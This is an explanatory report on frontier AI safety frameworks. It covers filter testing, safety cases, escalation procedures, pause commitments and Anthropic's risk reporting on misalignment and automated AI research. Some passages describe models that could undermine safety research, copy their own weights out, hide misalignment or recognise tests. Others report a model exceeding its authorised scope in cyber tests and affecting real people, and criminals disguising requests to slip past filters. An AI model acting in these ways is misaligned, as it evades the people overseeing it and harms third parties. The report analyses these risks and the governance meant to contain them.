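Weight security is probably the hardest of the three to test, since nobody can count the thefts it prevented. Tarnwood can pay a firm to attempt a theft, but the result means little unless Tarnwood specifies which attackers it is trying to stop. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to a scale from the research organisation RAND that grades security by the strength of the attacker it can withstand. Security Level 4 would protect against theft by state-level attackers, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

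### What the EU, California and OpenAI ask for

The EU's Code of Practice treats safety and security separately. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories promise safety mitigations that keep systemic risks acceptable throughout a model's life. For security, they set a goal that specifies which attackers they intend to stop, then choose measures to meet it, including protection for unreleased weights and against insiders. In the Model Report, a signatory describes its mitigations, explains how they meet the Code's requirements and states the limitations of its safety mitigations.

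California's SB 53 requires less detail and does not call for a test result for each safeguard. A large developer's framework must describe how the company applies mitigations, uses outsiders to assess whether they work, and reviews them before deploying a model or using it extensively internally. It must also describe how the company secures unreleased model weights.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to Tarnwood's table. OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report covering the routes to severe harm it has identified, the safeguards against them, their measured effectiveness, the remaining risk and any notable limitations. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards are enough for the model's abilities and the way OpenAI plans to release it. The framework gives only examples of safeguards, so a reader needs the Safeguards Report to know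 which ones a model has.

### Two filters and the assumption between them

Tarnwood's first filter checks each request and misses 1 percent of the harmful ones. Its second filter checks the model's answers and misses 10 percent of the harmful ones. If criminals send 2,000 harmful requests, 20 get past the first filter. The second filter's miss rate on those 20 may not be 10 percent, so the combined miss rate may not be 0.1 percent, or 2 requests in 2,000.

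That calculation assumes that the filters fail independently. Tarnwood measured the second filter's 10 percent miss rate on harmful answers of all kinds, but that filter matters only for the 20 requests that the first one missed, and these are probably the hardest to recognise. A criminal who presents an attack as a series of dull maintenance jobs may get past both filters for the same reason. If the second filter misses half of the 20, then 10 get through and the combined rate is 0.5 percent, five times the original figure. At worst, it misses all 20.

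The record therefore has to state whether Tarnwood measured the combined rate or multiplied the two filters' separate rates, assuming they were independent. Measuring is better, but it takes a lot of testing. If 2 of the 20 requests that fooled the first filter also got past the second, the 95 percent confidence interval for the second filter's miss rate on such requests would run from about 3 to 30 percent. Testers would have to send about 20,000 requests to collect 200 that fool the first filter.

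As with xAI's pass mark, repeated attempts raise the risk. If Tarnwood closes an account after 20 harmful requests and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 2 percent at the lower combined rate and nearly 10 percent at the higher one. Three of the ten staff in Tarnwood's test managed to open new accounts, so some criminals would get another 20 tries.

### Required controls or a required argument

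A framework also has to specify in advance what protections are required at each threshold. The developer can list the required controls for each level, or it can require an argument that the danger is contained without specifying how to contain it.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels took the first approach. By 2025, the security standard for level 3 specified which attackers it did and did not cover and required access controls, monitoring and audits. The deployment standard required several layers of defence, red-teaming (in which testers attack the safeguards), rapid fixes and rules for trusted users. A security team can budget for such a list years ahead. An outsider can ask whether each item exists, and a developer that lacks one has clearly broken its promise.

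A company can have every control on its list in place and still be unsafe, and the list may not cover methods that attackers invent later. Anthropic now calls specific lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid". According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also changed its policy because reaching a level under the old one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it.

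Anthropic had also loosened its lists before it dropped them. In October 2024 it replaced detailed requirements for level 3 with broader outcomes, which the Future of Life Institute later noted lacked actionable, measurable protocols. In May 2025, when it first deployed models with the new classifiers, it widened the group of insiders that level 3 security did not have to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the greater danger came from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards. It never clearly defined the standards for level 4.

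Since version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic has taken the second approach for future dangers. At its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. The policy suggests measures that this will probably require, but a developer could achieve the same result differently. For models that might sabotage their developer's work, the developer can at first base the argument on what the models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need further support for the argument, such as evidence that the models do not tend to deceive people.

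This approach focuses on the result and lets a developer replace a safeguard with a better one without rewriting its policy. It is harder to check because no single missing item shows that the developer has failed. Someone has to judge how strong the argument is, and Williams and Freund object that Anthropic largely assesses its own work. It sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

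The strong argument is also only an industry-wide recommendation, and Anthropic expects to meet it but does not guarantee that it will. Its own plan for the risks from chemical and biological weapons is still close to a list of protections. Anthropic will keep protections at least as robust as those of level 3, including classifiers, controls on users exempt from the classifiers, rewards for people who report flaws, and security for model weights.

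Tarnwood can likewise list its current controls, which anyone with access can check, and argue separately that they are enough. If a control then fails, Tarnwood can see which part of its argument no longer holds.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case sets out such an argument as a claim, the reasoning for it and the evidence behind the reasoning. Tarnwood's could look like this:

- **Claim.** Releasing the model on 15 March will not make criminal groups significantly more likely to shut down a hospital.
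- **Argument.** Such a group could use the model only through a paid account or by stealing the weights. The filters and account checks make the first route unreliable, and weight security closes the second to a group of this size.
- **Evidence.** The filter tests, the staff's attempts to open new accounts and the security firm's report.

Laying the argument out this way makes its weak points obvious. The security firm obtained the dummy file using an employee's laptop, so the evidence does not yet support the statement about weight security. The argument also omits a third route, in which criminals take over a legitimate customer's account.

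AI developers have only recently written safety cases about misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act autonomously in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a co-author called the report the first document from a frontier lab that could reasonably count as a safety case for misalignment risk.

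### The misalignment argument in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a much longer argument about misalignment. Anthropic considers whether its models could use their access to important systems to make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by undermining safety research or copying their own weights to outside computers. It focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Staff use both heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

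The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the reasoning step by step. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. Some is already known. Some could be unknown but pervasive, which means that it would show up across a broad range of inputs. The third kind is unknown and context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is:

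Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that mitigations fail to prevent

The risk from natural misalignment, meaning misalignment that nobody created on purpose, is the sum of the three terms. Anthropic fills in the formula with words instead of numbers and supports these descriptions with eight claims.

| Claim | What Anthropic claims | Its role in the argument |
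|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing) | Supports many of the other claims |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Harm from the known kind |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Probability of the pervasive kind |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Harm from the context-dependent kind |
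| 5 | Catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Share of harm prevented |
| 6 | Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Share of harm prevented |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | Covers routes to harm that Anthropic did not list |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Covers misalignment that someone creates on purpose |

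Claim 3 raises the same problem as Tarnwood's two filters. Anthropic bases it on four kinds of evidence. It rates unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and, separately, on its alignment tests. It gives a rating of "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, and the same rating based on an analysis of how it trained these models. Its overall rating is "very unlikely". Combining the evidence into a lower estimate makes sense if the four kinds would fail for different reasons, but a model that was good at hiding its misalignment might defeat several of them at once. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

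This part of the report lists four limitations. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, they may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Readers can see from these what would overturn the conclusion. However, thezvi complains that Anthropic concedes several objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged.

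The numbered claims make it easier for critics to be specific. thezvi objects to Claim 6 because pervasive misalignment that remains unknown has already escaped Anthropic's checks, so Anthropic has probably not mitigated it. thezvi also objects to Claim 7 because ruling out the eight routes on Anthropic's list does not rule out everything else.

METR, which has reviewed several of these reports, also works claim by claim. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* grades each notable claim on the rigour of the analysis and the adequacy of the information, and gives METR's view of whether the claim is right. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report, so they could judge its reasoning but could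 not examine the underlying evidence.

Anthropic thought its claims probably still supported the "very low" rating it had given in February, but it chose "low". In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute had published one such disclosure ten days before the Risk Report. In 9 of its 43 test runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the Risk Report. It published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) ten weeks later.

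Raising the rating was a sensible response to evidence that the company had not yet examined, but readers cannot tell how large the increase was. In April 2026 Anthropic had called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", so "very low" already covered more than one level of risk. In June Anthropic corrected the summary of a system card from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. thezvi points out that the ratings have no strict definitions and leans towards calling the risk "medium". thezvi also notes that Claim 8 puts the risk from engineered misalignment alone at "low", so the total can hardly be "very low". Even a rough range for each rating, such as less than 1 in 1,000 a year, would make the ratings easier to compare and dispute.

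### When other developers pose the same risk

A developer may accept that a risk is high and still go ahead because its own marginal risk is low. If Anthropic decides that the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly in this way, its Risk Report must also cover:

- how its current and future models compare with competitors' in both ability and mitigations;
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment;
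- any benefits of keeping its existing models or building more capable ones;
- what it did to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

The comparison has to cover mitigations because two equally capable models can add different amounts of risk. Suppose a rival's model succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts on Tarnwood's hospital test, and Tarnwood's succeeds in 11. Tarnwood's model seems to add very little risk on these scores alone, but criminals will probably choose it if the rival checks every customer's identity more thoroughly.

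Anthropic has expanded its use of this reasoning. Williams and Freund trace it to the first version of the policy, which allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this when any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent mitigations. Williams and Freund think that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and relied on this exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

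The main objection to the marginal risk argument is that every developer can use it at once. Suppose five companies sell equally dangerous models with equally good safeguards, and criminals using them carry out 30 serious attacks a year, compared with 5 without the models. If one company withdrew its model, the criminals would switch to another and there would still be 30 attacks. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although the five models together cause 25 extra attacks.

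A company that reasons this way may be honest. In this example, it would lose customers by withdrawing its model alone and would prevent no attacks. But each company treats the risk from the other four as fixed, when any of them could help to reduce it. A developer that relies on this argument should therefore record the 25 attacks a year as well as its own marginal risk of zero, and specify what would make it reconsider, such as rivals withdrawing their models. If the other four companies withdrew theirs, the fifth company's marginal risk would rise from 0 to 25 attacks a year without any change to its model.

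## Recording the decision and escalating when a threshold is reached

After the invented developer Tarnwood finished its hospital test in February 2027, one tester argued that the model would have crossed the threshold if the engineers had spent longer on its tools. Tarnwood decided to test this claim before the launch on 15 March. Two engineers spent three more weeks improving the tools, and the testers ran another 40 attempts with the same version of the model. The model succeeded in 23 of them, or 57.5 percent, compared with 11 the first time.

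The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 42 to 71 percent. Tarnwood's rule uses the upper end, so the model has crossed the 50 percent threshold, as it would have if the rule used the observed rate. The upper end is also slightly above 70 percent, where Tarnwood's security advisers think the real danger begins, so the safety margin may be gone. Even the lower end is above the 40 percent threshold one adviser preferred. The tester was right, and the model had this ability all along.

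### From the score to a decision

Tarnwood receives the score on 4 March, eleven days before the launch. It wrote its escalation procedure in December, when it adopted the threshold, so nobody has to argue about who is in charge.

| Step | Deadline after the score | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the score | 1 hour | Lead tester | Alert the head of security research and a named deputy |
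| Freeze the model | 4 hours | Head of security research, or the deputy | Suspend training, internal use and any planned release without asking anyone |
| Check the score | 2 working days | A tester from another team | Correct scoring mistakes, but not lift the freeze |
| Recommend a response | 4 working days | Head of safeguards | Propose release, restricted release, delay or an end to the project |
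| Object in writing | 5 working days | An engineer from another team, and anyone else who disagrees | Add an objection that nobody can edit or remove |
| Decide | 7 working days | Chief executive and head of security research | Lift the freeze, but only if both sign |
| Review | 15 working days | Safety committee of the board | Reverse the decision |

The freeze comes before the check because the people in charge can make a check last as long as they want. If Tarnwood checked first, staff would go on using the model in the meantime, and a company with a launch date might keep looking for mistakes until it found some.

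One person can freeze the model, but releasing it takes two, because a mistaken freeze sets Tarnwood back a few days while a mistaken release could leave a hospital without its network. A freeze can also end with access only partly restored. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company suspended internal access to a model, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

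Tarnwood requires one engineer to write an objection, because people who would never volunteer to criticise a colleague's recommendation may do it if it is their job. It also keeps the objections of people who lost the argument, because they may be useful later. It found out how capable its model was only because it had recorded one tester's disagreement in February and acted on it.

### What the EU and California require

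Under the EU's Code of Practice, whether a company can proceed with a model depends on whether it judges the risk acceptable. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a signatory must make that judgment before it deploys a model, and then decide whether to continue developing it, put it on the market or use it. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead. That can mean adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assessing the risk again.

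The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires a signatory that goes ahead to give its reasons in the Model Report, along with the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The signatory must also explain in the report how it made the decision and whether outsiders contributed to it.

The conditions are probably the most useful part because they specify what staff should watch for. An approval without conditions stays in force until someone thinks to question it.

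The Code also requires companies to assign four responsibilities: overseeing the risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that management, and checking that the whole process works. The executive in charge of monitoring can't also run the research or product work that creates the risk. Tarnwood follows the same principle by giving the second signature to its head of security research, not its head of product.

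California's SB 53 is much less specific. A large developer's framework must describe the review before deployment or extensive internal use, and the internal governance that ensures it happens. The law doesn't specify who should review a decision or how quickly. It does help staff whose objections are rejected, because the company must share reports from its anonymous channel, and its responses, with officers and directors at least quarterly.

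SB 53 doesn't define extensive internal use, so each developer has to decide when internal use needs a recorded decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California and the EU, applies to models the company has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model will get around oversight. Anthropic is more specific, requiring its Risk Reports to cover at least any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Staff could therefore use such a model for weeks before outsiders learn about it. The next Risk Report must then explain how the company decided to use the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

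Tarnwood could choose a simpler rule, such as requiring a signed decision before more than 50 employees use a model or before it runs unattended for more than a day.

### Who decides at four companies

The companies' published procedures differ in how much power they give to the people who assess the risk.

At Anthropic, experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues check it for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. The company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive this criticism before they decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, unless it depends heavily on marginal risk and needs their approval.

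Most of Anthropic's releases fall between Risk Reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the policy has no gate before release, and that the two executives can decide whatever they like regardless of the report. The officer must approve relevant release decisions, but the policy doesn't list tests that a model must pass first. thezvi would require the board and the Trust to approve any substantial increase in capabilities, and would give some technical staff a veto.

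Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The group's recommendation is one of the most valuable records to keep, because an outsider who could see it would know whether the leaders had overruled their own experts.

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company draws up a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, and councils such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve the plan. The framework gives several councils as examples, so a reader can't tell which one would make the final decision.

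NVIDIA's framework ties the level of approval to the model's risk score. For a low score, engineers document the results. A higher score requires approval from the leader of a business unit, and the highest requires approval from an independent committee. This saves senior people from reviewing low-risk models. But if engineers score a dangerous model too low, the people most likely to notice the mistake won't review it.

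### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Most of these procedures concern models that are ready to use, but a model can cause harm earlier, for example by breaking out of the computers it is being trained on. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for this stage. OpenAI now believes that continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documentation. It would like these documents to become full safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors.

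卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, goes through the procedure:

1. The training team writes the case. It covers how the team keeps training from producing misaligned behaviour, how it contains the model and how it monitors the run.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
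3. The training team replies.
4. Senior reviewers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, read the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
5. During the run, monitors send out alerts. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

The team must also have a plan to pause every affected run at once if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

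Individual vetoes make it more likely that someone stops a dangerous run. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 60 percent chance of spotting a serious flaw, independently of the others. If two of the three have to object, they will stop the run 65 percent of the time. If one objection is enough, they will stop it 94 percent of the time. Individual vetoes also cause more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10 percent of sound runs, individual vetoes will stop 27 percent of them, compared with 3 percent under majority rule. The reviewers won't really be independent, since they all read the same case and work for the same company, and some of them want the research to continue. The dissent report helps because it gives them a second account of the risk.

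Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody responds to an alert, whereas in an ordinary alert system it continues if the person on duty is asleep, busy or unwilling to decide. Tarnwood could do the same for its own freeze, ending access to the model after four hours if neither the head of security research nor the deputy has responded.

Someone must also be able to carry out a pause. OpenAI said in November that it can stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. Training also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

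OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what models do in training, tests and internal use. Board-level overseers can read the safety cases, and auditors get enough access to verify them. The senior leader of a run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident. This accountability counts in the leader's performance review.

OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them and expected to revise them within weeks, so they are weaker than a commitment. They apply to training, while the Preparedness Framework still governs releases and gives no adviser a veto.

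### Tarnwood's decision log

Tarnwood's log is short enough for a board member to read in five minutes. Every entry is invented.

| Date in 2027 | Entry | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March, 15:20 | The model succeeds in 23 of 40 attempts (interval 42–71%). The lead tester alerts the head of security research at 15:40 | Lead tester |
| 4 March, 17:05 | The model has crossed the threshold. Training stops. The internal coding tool switches to the previous model. Information security takes the backup copy of the weights offline and blocks access from laptops | Head of security research |
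| 8 March | A tester from another team rereads all 40 transcripts and finds no scoring mistakes. It would take ten false successes to change the result | Second tester |
| 9 March | Recommendation: delay the release until the stronger safeguards pass their tests, probably in August. Other options: launch on 15 March with the existing filters, which miss too many disguised requests; or sell only to 30 vetted security firms, whose accounts criminals could take over | Head of safeguards |
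| 10 March | Objection: the delay will cost $40 million, a rival already sells a model that scored 12 of 40, and Tarnwood should combine its two tests into 34 of 80. Reply: the rival's model had the weaker tools, criminals will use the better ones, and 34 of 80 also crosses the threshold (upper end 53%) | Head of sales; head of safeguards |
| 11 March | Objection: customers already use the previous model, and nobody has tested it with the new tools. Reply: agreed. The testers will do so by 26 March | Assigned engineer; head of security research |
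| 12 March | Decision: no release until the stronger safeguards pass. Until then, twelve people may use the model on isolated machines to build and test safeguards. Next decision on 2 August | Chief executive; head of security research |
| 19 March | The committee confirms the decision and asks for monthly progress reports | Chair of the board's safety committee |

The interim measures on 4 March deal with the coding tool, the backup site and employees' laptops, which Tarnwood had already noted as weaknesses in its record of safeguards. A company that had recorded only the strengths would have needed days to work out what to shut off.

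The objection of 11 March may turn out to be the most important entry. The previous model, which is already on sale, succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with the old tools. If the new tools doubled that to 6, the model would reach the early-warning level.

The log also shows which documents have to change. Tarnwood no longer has to send the EU a Model Report on 15 March, because it isn't putting the model on the market. Its next summary for California's Office of Emergency Services should cover the new result, because staff used the model internally until 4 March.

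If the safeguards pass in August, the log will need reasons for proceeding and the conditions under which they would fail. The conditions might read:

> This approval ends if the two filters together miss more than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests in a monthly test, if criminals use the model to take over a hospital network, or if anyone outside the company obtains the weights. The head of security research will then suspend access within four hours.

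### Promises to pause

Tarnwood's framework also limits what the people who sign can decide, because the company promises in it not to release a model that has crossed the threshold until the model's safeguards pass their tests. California can fine Tarnwood for breaking this promise, but the best-known promises to pause were voluntary, and the companies that made them have since changed them.

In May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. The Edge Singapore reported that OpenAI promised in 2023 to release only models it rated "medium" or "low". The rating took safeguards into account, so a dangerous model could qualify if its protections were good enough. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has no such rating. OpenAI can release a model at its High level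 once it judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It requires safeguards during development as well for a model at its Critical level.

Under version 3 of Anthropic's policy, whether the company must delay a model depends largely on its competitors. The policy requires a delay only for "highly capable" models, those that pass its threshold for automating AI research, and only in two situations. First, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost,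 Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

thezvi points out that this leaves out the most likely situation, a close race against a competitor with weaker safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases it hasn't listed, but doesn't promise to.

OpenAI's clause on relaxing safeguards leaves it room to adjust to rivals, and other developers leave themselves similar room. Google DeepMind presents its mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry, because some of them do little good unless other developers adopt them. Meta's highest risk level covers only models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a Meta model could fall below that level if a rival had an equally dangerous one.

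These clauses have different effects when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which is most of the time.

| Policy | Starting point | What can change it | If evidence about rivals is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Strong protections at each new level | A rival reaches, or is about to reach, the same level without equivalent protections | Strong protections stay |
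| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Protections it can promise alone | Rivals have strong protections, or Anthropic has a clear lead | No duty to delay |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Safeguards that match the model's level | A rival releases a similar model without them | Safeguards stay |

Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's change as a move to a lower baseline, which the company raises if others raise theirs. The old policy also allowed an exception because of rivals, but only if Anthropic had evidence that their safety was poor. Now the company has to wait only if it has evidence that their safety is good or that it is ahead of them. It admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

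### The charge of broken promises

thezvi accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people relied on when they made important decisions. From an outsider's point of view, the main purpose of the old safety levels was to tie Anthropic's hands, so that it would have to do what it had agreed even when that became expensive, or admit that it hadn't. A duty to make a strong argument doesn't do this if the company judges its own argument. thezvi also worries that Anthropic will stop maintaining the practical ability to pause, and may then not even consider it.

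Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic's promise always had an exception, but they say the company gave the impression that it was binding and didn't correct people who believed so. They argue that a pause would also have shown governments and rivals that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a Risk Report that describes the risk as unacceptably high and then defends the release won't have the same effect. They also fear that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken their own promises without becoming more open.

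They still prefer the new policy. In their view, Anthropic had three choices once it could not build the required protections in time. It could pause, fall behind and, by its own account, lose the ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would have given it an incentive to play down the risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They think an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep, and they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

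Another argument for the new arrangement is that people have less reason to understate the danger in a Risk Report if the report can't block a release. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, counts this as an advantage, and thezvi agrees that it should make the reports more honest.

The reply is convincing about Anthropic's choice in 2026, because keeping a promise that the company intended to escape would have misled people for longer. But it doesn't answer the complaint about the years before, when employees, customers and lawmakers could reasonably have mistaken a conditional promise for a firm one. It also gives them little reason to rely on the new promises. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn that a commitment is ending until the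 day it ends.

OpenAI gives a similar reason for wanting developers to agree on common limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind.

A company can make some commitments without waiting for an agreement, because it gives up little by keeping them, whatever its rivals do. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staffing or investment for safety goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level. thezvi wants companies to commit firmly to keeping the physical ability to pause. Tarnwood's freeze is another such commitment. It lasts at most seven working days unless the company decides to extend it, and Tarnwood could promise it publicly even if every competitor refused to do the same.

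## Two cases in which a threshold was reached

Tarnwood is invented, but two real companies faced similar decisions in 2026. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having reached its High level for cyberattacks. On 10 November Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Both companies acted before they had firm evidence that a current model had reached the threshold. Outsiders could see that each threshold now applied but had trouble working out the consequences.

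### How Anthropic defines automated research

Anthropic worries that AI could speed up AI research so much that other dangers, such as help with weapons, would develop very quickly. In its policy, Anthropic treats the threshold as met in either of two situations:

- **Substitution.** Its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
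- **Acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

For acceleration, the pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A doubling that came only from hiring people or buying computers would not count.

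Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Gains multiply from one year to the next, so a company at double the rate would improve about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, rather than 18-fold (2 × 9).

Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. A simple model from Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, helps to explain why. In Anthropic's example, if computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to reach 81. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress has to run three times as fast. Cotra assumes that its speed depends equally on researchers' labour and on the computing power available for experiments:

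Speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the speed takes nine times the labour. Doubling the labour would raise the speed by a factor of 1.4, and the year's total gain would go from 9-fold to about 14-fold. Cotra estimates that AI has to multiply labour by a factor of 4 to 9 to double overall progress, and by perhaps 10 after several fast months, because the easy improvements run out sooner.

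Anthropic revised the definition twice in 2026. In April it changed how it would judge whether it had reached the threshold, an update it called mostly clarification while acknowledging some changes of substance. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if progress was steady or slowing but still much faster than it would be without AI, because other factors might keep offsetting AI's contribution. The reasoning is sensible, but the change excludes one way of meeting the threshold, and it took effect on 8 July, a week before the date that the next Risk Report covered. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

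### A factor of 2, or slightly less

METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, on this subject. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic had to judge that possibility in the autumn.

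Anthropic rated the risk low in its August Risk Report, which describes its models as of 15 July. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before, because its best tests of research tasks had become too easy to measure further improvement.

In the public version of the report, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would be a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with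 81-fold at the threshold of 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early-warning threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it. Anthropic's "no" was therefore defensible, but readers of the public version could not tell how close the call had been. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

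### METR's assessment of the pace

On the same day, METR published a second, broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team studied training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, but they did not try the models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

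The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Brinsa and Lorica (2026) report how much the answer depends on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
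| Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, including evidence it could not publish | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

Translated into Anthropic's example, the range from 1.1 to 2.9 runs from an 11-fold gain in a year to one of nearly 600-fold.

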